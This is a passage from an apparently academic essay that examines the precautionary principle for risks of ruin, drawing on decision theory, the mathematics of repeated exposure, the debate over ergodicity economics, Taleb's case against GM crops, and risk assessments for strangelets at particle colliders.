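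His argument uses a weaker Archimedean condition than Peterson's. Steel had objected that exact offsetting makes no sense if we can only sort outcomes into rough classes such as "excellent", "good", "poor" and "catastrophic". Stefánsson therefore requires only that some increase in the chance of catastrophe can be *at least* made up for. To see how the argument goes, put two more pesticides between the old one and the new one:

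| | Good harvests | Poor harvests | Dead river |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the old pesticide) | 40 | 59 | 1 |
| B | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| C | 60 | 37 | 3 |
| D (the new pesticide) | 70 | 26 | 4 |

Each step adds 1 chance in 100 of a dead river, which is too little to trigger the rule, and the regulator thinks the better harvests make up for the added risk. So B is at least as good as A, C is at least as good as B, and D is at least as good as C. If her preferences are transitive, D is at least as good as A. But D's risk is 3 in 100 higher than A's, so under the minimal rule A is better than D.

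A regulator with these preferences would be willing to switch from A to B, from B to C and from C to D. She would then pay to go back to A, and someone could offer her the same trades again. Decision theorists call this a money pump, and they usually take it as a sign that something is wrong with the preferences.

The other way to ignore small risks is to set a threshold. The regulator rules out an option if its chance of catastrophe is above the threshold and an alternative's is not. Below the threshold, she weighs costs and benefits in the ordinary way. This version doesn't make her preferences circular. If the threshold is 2 in 100, A and B are both preferable to C and D, and she chooses between A and B by comparing their harvests.

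Stefánsson objects that the threshold makes the answer depend on how we divide up the decision. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 100, and three unrelated pesticides each have a 0.4 in 100 chance of killing the river. If the regulator considers each pesticide alone, its risk is below the threshold and its benefits justify approving it. But if the regulator considers all three together, the chance of killing the river is about 1.2 in 100, and the rule favours approving none of them.

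This violates the plausible requirement that if one plan is at least as good as another in each of its parts, and the parts don't affect each other, it should be at least as good overall. For example, if you would rather live in Boston than in Miami in every season, you should prefer to live there all year. A regulator who uses the threshold can't rely on this requirement, so she can't safely judge each chemical on its own when a farmer applies to use it. Stefánsson says the regulator would have to consider every chemical that anyone might ever want approved.

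This is a real difficulty for an agency, but much less damaging than a money pump. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, acknowledges that many other rules give conflicting advice when trivial harms add up to a serious one. The verdict on the whole package also seems right, since the death of a river is just as bad whichever pesticide causes it. An agency could keep a running total of the risk it has approved, but the first applicants might then use up everyone else's allowance.

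### The way out for ruin

Restricting the principle to ruin does not by itself avoid the theorem, because the same conflict arises if we replace the dead river with human extinction. But the restriction gives the defender a better reason to reject the Archimedean condition, because she only has to reject it for ruin. She can still weigh arsenic deaths against water bills, and deny only that ordinary benefits can make up for a greater chance of extinction.

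The resulting rule can be consistent. Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle*, use a model that gives each option two scores. The first is minus the probability of catastrophe, and the second is the expected value of everything else. The regulator chooses the option with the higher first score and uses the second only to break ties. If the catastrophe is extinction rather than a dead river, the old pesticide's first score is −0.01 and the new one's is −0.04, so she keeps the old one. She would keep it even if good harvests were worth ten million instead of 10.

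Stefánsson notes that this model satisfies all the standard axioms of expected utility theory except continuity, the axiom that requires Archimedean trade-offs. Boyer-Kassem has since adopted a more general version of the model himself, in a working paper on discrimination in blood donation (Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne, 2023).

So Peterson's theorem doesn't show that precaution against ruin is incoherent. But to escape the theorem, the principle must give avoiding ruin lexical priority over every other aim, meaning that no gain in those aims can offset even a minute increase in the probability of ruin.

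Ruin is at least the most plausible candidate for this priority. If catastrophe were defined as a certain number of patients in intensive care, one more patient could mean that no economic benefit, however large, was enough, which is absurd. Stefánsson allows that extinction may be different in kind from a disaster that humanity barely survives, which would make the line between them less arbitrary.

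### Softer rules

To avoid lexical priority, the defender could adopt a cautious rule described by Stewart, under which the regulator considers trade-offs first and precaution second. It applies when the evidence supports a range of probabilities. The regulator first keeps every option that has the highest expected value on at least one probability in the range. From these, she chooses the option whose lowest expected value across the range is highest.

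In the earlier case, approving the new pesticide is worth 15 in an ordinary year and −1,000 in a flood year, while keeping the old one is worth 7 and 6. If the chance of a flood is somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50, the expected value of approval ranges from about 14 down to −5.3, while that of the old pesticide is always about 7. Each option has the higher expected value for some flood probabilities in that range, so both pass the first stage. At the second stage she keeps the old pesticide, because its lowest expected value is about 7, compared with −5.3 for approval.

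Now suppose better records show that the chance of a flood is at most 1 in 500. Approval is then worth at least 12.97, which is more than the old pesticide is worth at every probability in that range. The rule therefore eliminates the old pesticide at the first stage, and precaution plays no part in the choice.

If ruin has a finite value, this rule doesn't give it lexical priority, because large enough benefits can justify some chance of ruin. The rule also differs from the minimal rule, because it allows an option that is much more likely to be fatal whenever that option has the higher expected value across the whole range. If the range contains only one probability, the rule is the same as maximising expected value. Who sets the range also matters a great deal, since a single pessimistic estimate may be enough to change the decision.

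Peterson prefers to use precaution only as a rule about belief, not choice, and the rule favours false alarms over missed dangers. He argues that if the people running the TGN1412 trial had expected a dangerous reaction, they would not have given the drug to all six volunteers at almost the same time. He rejects the reversed burden of proof, though, because he thinks anyone who makes a claim has to support it, including the claim that something is hazardous.

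The theorem doesn't apply to a rule of this kind, and the rule doesn't require lexical priority. But it puts the caution in the regulator's beliefs, where it is harder to see. If she deliberately leans towards believing in danger and then maximises expected value, an outsider may not be able to tell how much of her decision came from the evidence and how much from the leaning.

Taleb and colleagues want more than this, since they intend their principle to stop people from taking certain actions. It is a threshold version because it requires near-certainty that an action is safe. It can be consistent, but no ordinary benefit could justify an action whose risk is above the threshold. Below the threshold, the problem of the three pesticides returns, because many technologies that are each almost certainly safe may not be almost certainly safe together.

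## What does the mathematics of ruin prove?

A rule that no ordinary benefit can outweigh needs a strong justification, and Taleb and colleagues look for one in probability theory. They claim that people who keep taking small risks of ruin are certain to be ruined eventually, and that no later gain can undo it. They also claim that ruin becomes more likely the less we can trust our models, and that its harm is infinite, so cost-benefit analysis can't handle it. Much of this is standard mathematics. But the infinite harm, which is the main reason for excluding cost-benefit analysis, is an assumption about value.

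### Small risks taken often

Suppose an action has a probability p of causing ruin. Someone who takes it once survives with probability 1 − p. Someone who takes it n times has to survive every time, so if the risk stays the same, the chance of survival is (1 − p)ⁿ. Taleb and colleagues use a risk of 1 in 10,000 as their example, which works out as follows:

| Times taken | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
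| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

However small p is, the chance of survival falls towards zero as n grows. As with the three pesticides, a regulator who judges each exposure separately will miss the total risk. Taleb and colleagues add that anyone who finds a "one-off" risk reasonable should also find the next one reasonable. They conclude that "we must consider any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable".

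That conclusion is too strong, because a society that keeps a running total of its risk can accept a risk once and refuse it later. For example, it could take this risk 100 times and then stop, keeping its total chance of ruin below 1 per cent. The formula matters most for activities that continue year after year with no planned end. It adds nothing for a single gamble. The chance of survival is then 99.99 per cent, and whether that is high enough depends on what the gamble is for.

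The formula also assumes that the risk stays the same. If the risk is instead 10 per cent in the first period and halves in every period after that, the chance of surviving for ever is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, or about 81 per cent. In general, the chance of surviving for ever is above zero exactly when the risks add up to a finite total, provided that each risk is below 100 per cent and is the chance of ruin for those who have survived so far. In this example, the risks add up to 20 per cent.

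Ruin can be certain even if the risk keeps shrinking. If the risk falls from 10 per cent in the first period to a half, then a third, then a quarter of that, and so on, the sum of the risks grows without limit and ruin is certain eventually. But it may take a very long time. The chance of surviving the first 100 periods is about 59 per cent, and the chance of surviving a million is about 24 per cent.

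The gambler in the textbooks can also avoid ruin. Suppose he starts with $10, stakes $1 at a time against a casino with unlimited money, and wins 60 per cent of his bets. His chance of ever going broke is only about 1.7 per cent, because his fortune tends to grow, which makes bankruptcy less likely.

Whether humanity resembles this gambler is an empirical question. Taleb and colleagues think humanity is becoming more fragile because trade and transport now carry shocks between places that used to be isolated. They may be right, but this doesn't follow from the ruin theorems.

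### What the barrier changes

With an absorbing barrier, the order of events matters. A firm with $50 in cash that loses $100 this year and would have gained $200 next year is bankrupt before the gain arrives. Without the barrier, it could have borrowed to cover the loss and come out $100 ahead. Averaging the two years' results misses the bankruptcy.

The barrier also limits what people can learn from experience. Survivors of an earthquake can strengthen their buildings, but nobody can do this after extinction. Taleb and colleagues therefore reject the argument that a technology must be safe because it hasn't destroyed us yet. They compare this to calling Russian roulette safe after one pull of the trigger. They say a clean record is weak evidence of safety unless it is very long.

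The Earth has survived trillions of variations a day for 3 billion years, so they treat ordinary natural risks as having practically zero probability of causing ruin. Their argument needs something like this, because if nature also carries a real risk of ruin, the repeated-exposure formula makes ruin inevitable whatever people do.

But life in general has a much longer record of survival than humanity. A statistician's rule of thumb is that after n trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the risk per trial is below 3/n. Three billion years of life would put the annual risk of losing all life below about 1 in a billion. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, which puts the annual risk of human extinction below about 1 in 100,000. Both limits may be too optimistic, since nobody would be around to record a failure.

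Taleb and colleagues discuss mass extinctions, which have occurred millions of years apart, possibly when meteorites or volcanoes filled the atmosphere with gas and dust. Life recovered each time, but a similar event could end humanity.

No policy reduces the risk to zero. A society that gave up every new technology would still face asteroids and volcanoes, and if their annual risk never fell, ruin would eventually be certain. Policies can differ only in how likely ruin is by a given date. To choose between them, we have to compare probabilities, which we can't do if we treat every genuine risk as inevitable.

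### Does doubt make ruin more likely?

Taleb and colleagues argue that distrust of climate models is a reason to do more about emissions, though people who distrust the models often take it as a reason to do less.

Suppose a model predicts that we will end up 5 units above the barrier on average, and the possible outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The chance of ruin is then about 3 in 10 million. If we trust the model less and double the standard deviation, the chance rises to about 6 in 1,000. The average stays the same because the best outcomes improve as much as the worst ones deteriorate, but those better outcomes don't help anyone who has crossed the barrier.

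How far uncertainty raises the chance of ruin depends on the distribution of outcomes. Where extreme events are very rare, more uncertainty might raise the chance from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰, which Taleb and colleagues consider harmless. Where the distribution has fat tails, meaning that extreme events are likely enough to dominate the total, the chance is higher to begin with and the increase matters.

This is true in many cases, but not in all. Taleb and colleagues illustrate it with graphs that keep the average fixed and above the barrier. If the model instead predicts that we will end up 1 unit below the barrier, doubling the standard deviation from 1 to 2 units lowers the chance of ruin from 84 to 69 per cent, so doubting a model that predicts ruin gives some reason for hope. The average may also move. A sceptic who thinks that climate models exaggerate warming expects a different outcome from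 the modellers, and is not merely less certain than they are.

Uncertainty about p can also lower the calculated chance of ruin from repeated exposure. Suppose a new technology is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 2 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin with each use. On average, the first use still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin. But after 10,000 uses, the chance of ruin is 43 per cent instead of 63 per cent, because the technology may be harmless. For the same reason, the chance never rises above 50 per cent, however long people use the technology.

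Many disputes about technology are closer to this than to repeated rolls of a die. People disagree, for example, about whether genetically modified crops could cause global harm at all. If they can't, planting another million fields adds no risk of it. A 50 per cent chance of ruin would still be an excellent reason not to go ahead, but it is not the certainty that the simple formula gives.

### Is the cost of ruin infinite?

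To exclude cost-benefit analysis, Taleb and colleagues need a claim about how bad ruin is, as well as how likely it is. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so they count its harm as infinite. Multiplying infinity by any probability above zero still gives infinity, while they hold that the possible gains are "necessarily finite". Even if our best estimate of the probability is zero, any uncertainty about that estimate makes the expected harm infinite.

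In 2015 a reader challenged this on the blog of the statistician Andrew Gelman, using a remark from the paper itself. Taleb and colleagues reply to the objection about crossing the road partly by saying that a human life is bounded in duration. The reader inferred that the value one person can get from life is also bounded, and so is the total for everyone who might ever live. Extinction would stop that total from growing, but it wouldn't reduce it to minus infinity. Another commenter doubted that the gains had to be finite, since the benefits of genetically modified crops might be infinite too, or at least very large. (Gelman himself was generally sympathetic to Taleb, and agreed that global risks need different treatment from risks to individuals.)

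The objection holds if humanity's future is finite, and the repeated-exposure formula is a reason to think that it is. Suppose natural hazards give humanity a constant 1 in a million chance of extinction each year. Its expected future is then a million years. An action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction would shorten that future by 100 years on average. Very few products could justify so large a loss, but it is finite, so we can compare it with other things.

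For instance, an action with the same one-off risk might permanently reduce the natural risk by a tenth. The reduction would add about 111,000 years to humanity's expected future, and the one-off risk would subtract roughly 100, so anyone who wanted humanity to last as long as possible should take the action.

The loss could still be infinite if the annual risk kept falling towards zero, or if the value of each year kept growing without limit. But the argument that ruin is inevitable is strongest when that risk doesn't fall.

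Treating ruin as an infinite loss would also help a supporter of precaution less than it seems. Since no policy brings the risk of ruin to zero, every policy has an infinite expected loss, and comparing expected losses can't even show that a 1 in a billion chance of extinction is better than a 1 in 2 chance. A supporter can sensibly say that we should choose the lower chance, but this is the lexical priority discussed in the previous section, and it rests on a judgement about what matters most rather than on the arithmetic of infinity.

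Taleb and colleagues argue that new interventions tend to create new systemic risks, so it is usually better to stop whatever is causing a threat than to add something to counter it. This is their answer to the suggestion that technology might prevent ruin as well as cause it. The advice is reasonable for many man-made dangers, but it doesn't help with an asteroid, because there is no activity to stop.

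The paper's argument doesn't really need infinity, though. Elsewhere, the paper uses expected value to argue that a strong reaction to a small probability is rational if the harm is large enough. If extinction would mean losing a million years of human life, expected value already supports a great deal of caution.

### The coin that makes the average player poorer

Taleb has another reason for distrusting averages, which is that "the presence of ruin does not allow cost-benefit analyses". HdM Stuttgart's *Ergodicity and the Revolutionizing of Systems* (2021) quotes the passage, in which he also credits the physicist Ole Peters with showing him how deep the flaw in decision theory was.

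Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, described a bet on a fair coin in which heads increases your wealth by 50 per cent and tails reduces it by 40 per cent. The average gain is 5 per cent a toss. But one head and one tail multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of 10 per cent over two tosses, or about 5 per cent a toss.

Suppose a bet increases a player's money by 50 per cent on heads and cuts it by 40 per cent on tails. If four players start with $100 each and between them get every possible result of two tosses, they end with $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average has risen to $110.25, but three of the four have lost money. After 100 tosses, the average over a very large number of players is about $13,000, while a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has about 52 cents. Only 14 per cent of players have more than they started with, and a few extremely lucky ones hold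 most of the money.

Peters calls a quantity ergodic if its average over time, for one case, equals its average over all possible cases. Wealth in this game is non-ergodic. He argues that economists are wrong to evaluate such a bet by its average over all possible cases, because each person experiences only one of them. He recommends choosing whatever makes your wealth grow fastest over the long run, an approach now known as ergodicity economics.

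The player in this example is never ruined. She keeps 60 per cent of her wealth even on a bad toss, so she never reaches zero, and a long enough run of heads would make her rich again. She can also fix the problem by betting less. If she stakes only a quarter of her wealth each time, a head and a tail together multiply it by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, so her wealth grows by about 0.6 per cent a toss.

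Ruin doesn't require non-ergodicity either. If a light bulb has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each day and nobody replaces it, it will certainly fail eventually. Over an endless period, the share of days on which any one bulb is lit falls to zero, and so does the share of bulbs still lit in a large batch. The two averages agree, so the process is ergodic by Peters's definition, even though every bulb eventually reaches an absorbing barrier.

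### Economists reply to Peters

Peters's coin would still help the case against cost-benefit analysis if it showed that averaging over possible outcomes is a mistake in general. Most economists who have responded deny that it does.

*Expected utility theory* averages how much each outcome is worth to a person (its utility) instead of the money, so it doesn't recommend maximising average wealth. It develops Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 suggestion that an extra dollar is worth less to someone the richer she is. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, as Bernoulli proposed, the theory also advises against Peters's bet. Bernoulli would reject the bet because of how much the player values money, whereas Peters rejects it because it makes her poorer over time.

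The economist Paul Samuelson objected to maximising long-run growth decades before Peters's paper. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, a reprint of a 1971 article, Samuelson (2011) rejected the idea that the fastest-growing strategy in a long enough series of bets must be the best, or nearly the best, for everyone. It is the best for people whose utility is logarithmic. Someone who values every dollar equally might take Peters's bet 100 times without making a mistake in arithmetic, reckless as that may seem. She would accept an 86 per cent chance of ending up poorer because the remaining 14 per cent includes some vast fortunes.

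Samuelson also warned that the fastest-growing strategy, which gamblers know as the Kelly criterion, can lose heavily over any finite period. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) defended the strategy but accepted this point and illustrated it with a simulation. An investor started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14 per cent on the stake. She finished with more than $100,000 in 166 of 1,000 runs, but with $18 in the worst run. She couldn't go bankrupt as long as she didn't borrow, since she never staked everything.

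Growth maximisers aren't especially cautious. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compared how an investor should divide her money between shares and a safe asset under ergodicity economics, which maximises growth, and under expected utility theory. If shares return on average 5 percentage points more than the safe asset, with a volatility of 20 per cent, she maximises growth by putting 125 per cent of her wealth into shares, borrowing the extra. Under expected utility theory, the amount depends on her aversion to risk. If that is three times as strong as with logarithmic utility, she should put only about 42 per cent into shares.

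Toda mainly objects that ergodicity economics makes very few testable predictions. He asks, for example, what it predicts about someone who earns, spends and saves over a lifetime. The word "pseudoscience" seems too harsh, because Toda accepts that the theory makes one testable prediction, in the portfolio problem.

Peters and Adamou (2018, revised September 2026) argue in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* that people's apparent taste for risk should change with the way their wealth grows. People should act as if they valued every dollar equally when gains and losses are fixed sums, and as if their utility were logarithmic when gains and losses are percentages of wealth. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* by giving the same people about $150 and 312 choices under each condition, and found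 roughly the predicted change.

In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) had criticised a preliminary version of the experiment. Only 10 of the 312 choices in each condition affected the payment, and the experimenters capped the winnings at about $560, so wealth didn't grow in the way the theory assumes. The percentage bets were also harder to work out, which could have made people more wary of them.

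Two other critics, Matthew Ford and John Kay, argued that the theory works only where no measurable uncertainty remains. Peters and his co-authors answered in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (2023) that the uncertainty in those cases is large, and that the experiments support predictions that expected utility theory doesn't make. None of this settles much about precaution, because even if people do bet to make their wealth grow, it doesn't follow that a government should treat extinction the same way.

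Peters's deeper objection is that expected utility theory treats a person as if she could share her winnings with copies of herself in parallel universes. Doctor and colleagues reply that it does not. Someone facing a single choice has to consider several outcomes, only one of which will happen, and she can use the theory to weigh them without expecting to receive the average.

They also give an example in which the growth rule goes wrong. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. The first divides her wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving her with less than a cent. The second has a 9,999 in 10,000 chance each round of multiplying her wealth by 10, and otherwise divides it by 10 to the power of 200,000. Almost everyone would choose the second, which gives her a better than 99.9 per cent chance of ending up with $10 million. But the first has the higher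 average growth rate, because the tiny chance of an almost total loss greatly lowers the second's average.

Peters could reply that three rounds are too few, because the huge losses would eventually come if the second process went on for ever. But he had already conceded in *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) that averages over time matter in practice only if the system has time to go through the relevant range of outcomes. A decision about a single dangerous technology may be much more like three rounds than an endless series.

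Growth maximisers choose the bet with the highest average logarithm of wealth. The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a bet with any chance of leaving you with exactly nothing has an average growth rate of minus infinity, whether that chance is 1 in 2 or 1 in a trillion. The growth rule therefore treats ruin as infinitely bad, as the infinite-cost premise does, and can't rank two options that both carry some risk of it.

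## How can a risk of ruin be told from an ordinary risk?

If no benefit can outweigh a risk of ruin, whether the principle is workable depends almost entirely on which activities count as carrying one. It must cover few enough activities to avoid Sunstein's paralysis, but enough to apply in time. Taleb and colleagues think we can identify these activities without predicting any particular disaster. Scientists often can't say what will go wrong in a complex system, but by studying how its parts are connected they may be able to say whether harm would spread.

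### The four quadrants

Taleb and colleagues sort risks by whether exposure is local or systemic and by whether the tails are thin or fat. A distribution has thin tails if no single case can change the total much. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, so one more person hardly changes the weight of a crowd. Wealth has fat tails, because one person can own more than the poorest two billion.

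| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | I: safe | II: safe, but calculate the risks |
| Fat tails | III: safe with rigorous risk management | IV: apply the precautionary principle |

The rows and columns are closely linked. If a thousand towns have unrelated mishaps, the good and bad years largely cancel out and the total is predictable. But if trouble in one town causes trouble in the next, a single event can outweigh all the others. Taleb and colleagues think this kind of dependence produces fat tails, so quadrant II may be nearly empty, and what distinguishes a risk of ruin from an ordinary risk is mostly whether the harm spreads.

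A risk can fall in quadrant IV without being a risk of ruin, as the crash of 2008 did. So the table can only identify candidates for the precautionary principle. Deciding whether the principle applies also requires asking whether the system could recover, which is largely what the dispute over crops is about.

### Tinkering and engineering

Nobody can observe a new technology's rare, extreme harms in advance, so Taleb and colleagues look at how people developed it. In bottom-up tinkering, such as traditional plant breeding, people make small changes in one place, and the harmful ones die out before they spread. In top-down engineering, a designer makes a large change and many people adopt it at once. Taleb and colleagues cite an attempt to modernise air traffic control, which cost between $3 billion and $6 billion and was abandoned because the engineers couldn't evaluate the risks of switching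 over.

This distinction seems to be as much about the speed and scale of adoption as about design. The paper illustrates the danger of monoculture with the nineteenth-century potato famine, but farmers had bred those potatoes in the ordinary way. Evolution also produces viruses that jump from animals to people. Taleb and colleagues explain that such viruses are dangerous because they have left the host they evolved in. That is a fair point, but the danger then comes from the change of surroundings, whether or not anyone designed the organism.

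They likewise prefer removing threats to adding countermeasures. To reduce hunger, for example, they would have the United States turn less maize into ethanol before relying on new crops. They also recommend barriers that stop harm from spreading. A barrier can make an activity's risk local instead of systemic, so that people can experiment and learn from failure.

### Crossing the road and the Loch Ness monster

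A common objection to the precautionary principle is that crossing the road is dangerous, so a cautious person should stay at home. Taleb and colleagues answer that people look before they cross, and that one pedestrian's death doesn't cause others to die. Across a population, road deaths have thin tails. The philosopher Rupert Read, one of those colleagues, points out in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* that staying at home has its own dangers, such as lack of exercise. He concludes that we have to ask what is cautious on balance, and Sunstein could agree with that.

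Critics also say that because nobody can disprove the existence of the Loch Ness monster, a believer in precaution should act as if it existed. Taleb and colleagues reply that the monster could hurt only people at Loch Ness, and that its existence is irrelevant to the decisions in question.

This works for the Loch Ness monster, but the critic can invent a more dangerous one. Suppose someone claims that a new radio frequency will wake a creature that eats everybody. The harm would be global and permanent, and the claim would bear on a real decision. We ignore it because we have no reason to believe it.

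Read accepts a limit of this kind. Following Wittgenstein, he argues that all inquiry must take some things for granted, and he invokes precaution where science indicates a "real (not merely a 'logical') possibility" of very great harm. Telling a risk of ruin from an ordinary risk therefore depends on judging how plausible the harm is, as well as on whether it would spread.

### Why crops but not reactors?

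Taleb and colleagues treat a small amount of nuclear power as an ordinary risk. A meltdown can be terrible, but its effects are mostly local and scientists have studied them extensively, so a cost-benefit analysis makes sense. They would apply the precautionary principle to large-scale nuclear power, and they leave the threshold to "direct analysis".

Nassim Taleb and his co-authors think genetically modified (GM) crops fall under the precautionary principle even in small amounts. Genes from these crops can pass into wild plants, and nobody can then remove them. When farmers plant the same variety over huge areas, one failure can affect all of them. Food made from GM crops also reaches almost everyone. By 2014, nearly 90 per cent of American maize was genetically modified.

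The point about food fits badly with the definition of systemic harm. A toxin in maize might injure millions of people, but the injury wouldn't pass from one person to another. Taleb and colleagues exempt vaccines because they see no systemic risk in them, though a vaccine can also reach most of humanity. If wide exposure is enough to make a risk systemic, the principle should cover vaccines too; if not, the case against GM crops rests on harm that spreads through ecology and the food supply.

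This classification has had some legal influence. Read and Burnham report in *Risky Business* that the Supreme Court of the Philippines relied on the precautionary principle to rule against GM crops, and that defenders of the ruling cited the paper. The court set aside its December 2015 ruling in July 2016 because the disputed field trials had already ended.

Many biologists think it is wrong to classify genetically modified crops as a risk of ruin. Parrott Lab, a research group at the University of Georgia, understands the feared disaster as one crop replacing all others and a disease then destroying it. The group objects that no plant species grows everywhere. A variety has to suit the local temperature, soil and day length, and this takes far more genes than anyone has seen move between plants. Most plant diseases also occur only in particular conditions. And if such a crop were possible,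 conventional breeders could presumably produce it too.

The NESS's *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), a post on a sceptics' blog, agrees that real risks of ruin should almost never be tolerated but denies that GM crops pose one. Invasive species can devastate an ecosystem, but the ecosystem usually settles into a new balance. Tagliabue (2015), in *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, objects that GM organisms share no feature that would justify treating them as one category.

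Taleb and colleagues can answer that Parrott Lab has ruled out only one route to ruin and that there may be others nobody has thought of. But unknown routes might exist for conventional crops as well. To single out GM crops, they need a reason to think unknown routes are more likely with those crops, so the argument again depends on biology.

### Do you need to ask the carpenter?

Taleb and colleagues say they don't need to be biologists. To learn a gambler's chance of ruin at roulette, they argue, we ask a probabilist, not the carpenter who built the wheel. Gelman liked this reply. When the biologist Trevor Charles asked for evidence, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) repeated it in *Response to review by Trevor Charles*, saying that arguments from probability don't require biological citations.

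They are right about the arithmetic. A probabilist can work out how quickly a gambler will go broke at given odds without knowing carpentry. But he needs to know how many slots the roulette wheel has, and whether any of them means ruin. An article on Big Think similarly argues that the mathematics may not require biology, but that anyone who proposes a biological route to ruin needs to understand biology.

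Their exchange with Charles supports this. When he asked how to tell a global risk from a local one, they pointed to bank failures, blackouts and epidemics, in which harm spreads through connections. They inferred that ecosystems, being networks too, could fail the same way. But they wrote in their original paper that oceans, mountains and differences in climate stop most natural disturbances from spreading. Whether those barriers would also stop an engineered gene depends on the plant and its relatives.

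Charles also asked which techniques count as genetic modification. In reply, they cited a 2004 ranking from the US National Academy of Sciences that rated mutation breeding the technique most likely to have unintended effects. Breeders expose plants to radiation or chemicals and keep the useful mutants, which most countries regulate as conventional crops. Taleb and colleagues disputed the ranking, partly because such mutations resemble natural ones more closely than engineered changes do. They may be right, but this is a disagreement about genetics, not about how to tell a risk of ruin from an ordinary risk.

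Taleb and colleagues also rely on other people's expertise about nuclear reactors, where they are willing to use cost-benefit analysis because specialists have studied the risks. Specialists can be overconfident or have something to sell, and Taleb and colleagues list drugs such as thalidomide whose dangers experts missed. That is a reason to check what specialists say, but placing a technology in a quadrant still requires their expertise.

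### What has happened in the fields since 2014?

*Environmental Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Noack, Engist and colleagues, 2024) reports that GM crops covered 190 million hectares by 2019, or 13 per cent of the world's arable land. Nothing resembling ruin has followed. The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) reviewed almost 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that these crops are riskier to eat than conventional ones. Genes had moved into wild plants, but the report found no example of this harming the environment. It recommended regulating new plants by their characteristics rather than by the process that produced them, which conflicts with the distinction between tinkering and engineering.

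But farmers have grown these crops commercially only since 1996. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, 30 years without a catastrophe show only that the annual risk is below about 10 per cent. Stronger reassurance has to come from what biologists know about how genes and diseases spread.

Some of that knowledge is worrying. In *Continued overexpression of EPSPS transgene enhances fitness in multigeneration crop–wild rice hybrids*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) crossed a herbicide-tolerant rice with two populations of wild rice. In the fifth generation, hybrids with the added gene still tended to produce more seeds than hybrids without it. Such a gene could well persist and spread in the wild, as Taleb and colleagues feared, but more vigorous wild rice is far less serious than the collapse of an ecosystem.

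The failures so far look recoverable. *Quantifying yield losses from Bt resilience among maize cultivars in South Africa* tracks the extra yield from GM maize, much of which carries a bacterial gene that protects it from insects, across 85,133 field-trial observations. The gain peaked at about 0.55 tonnes per hectare around 2006, fell almost to zero by 2014 after reports of resistant pests, and then rebounded to about 0.75 tonnes.

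Many of the best-documented effects of GM crops come from changes in how people farm. Noack and colleagues cite a study from Brazil in which herbicide-tolerant soybeans led to more weedkiller in rivers and higher infant mortality. They also cite evidence that insect-resistant cotton prevented millions of pesticide poisonings in India. Brookes (2026), in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*, estimates that GM crops have reduced the total weight of pesticides used by 6.5 per cent, but weight is a poor guide to harm because some pesticides are much more toxic than others.

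Long-term data on insects and soil microbes are still scarce, so there could be unnoticed damage. But the benefits and harms vary so much with the gene and the place that judging each crop separately seems much better than putting them all in quadrant IV.

### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Everyone agrees that the harm feared from particle colliders would be ruin. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, New York, in 2000, some people worried that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that could turn ordinary nuclei into more strangelets until they had consumed the Earth.

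*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk (2016)* quotes the physicists Glashow and Wilson on the conditions needed for a collider to cause a strangelet disaster. Strangelets would have to exist, form fairly stable lumps and have a negative charge, although theory strongly favours a positive one. The collider would also have to be able to create them, which Glashow and Wilson considered "exceedingly unlikely".

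Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger, one of them for Brookhaven. Besides theoretical arguments, they used evidence from cosmic rays, which have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without turning it into strange matter. Taleb and colleagues trust this kind of evidence, a very long series of natural trials. But to turn it into a limit on the risk, the reviewers had to make assumptions about how strangelets form, how fast they move and how they interact with other matter. Depending on the assumptions, the Brookhaven group's revised upper limit for ten years of operation ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000.

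Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied these limits by the world's population. A 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to 60,000 expected deaths, and the other group's main limit, 1 in 50 million, amounts to 120. Kent, a Cambridge physicist, stressed that these were upper limits and the real risk could be far smaller.

He objected mainly to the reviewers calling such limits reassuring. In the first version of their review, the Brookhaven group said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The other group said it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, although their limit didn't rule out that the Earth would probably be destroyed in that time.

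After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven group removed its reassurances and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable, though it still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient. Kent noted in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the group also acknowledged that every limit based on what has happened in nature would be invalid if strangelets had particular unfortunate properties.

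Kent compared the collider with policy on radiation and argued that the annual risk should be no more than about 1 in 10¹⁵, even if we give no weight to future generations. He wanted society to agree on limits before anyone proposed an experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it. His criticism partly supports Taleb and colleagues' suspicion of specialists. The physicists were the right people to ask about strangelets, but they had no special authority on how much risk the public should bear.

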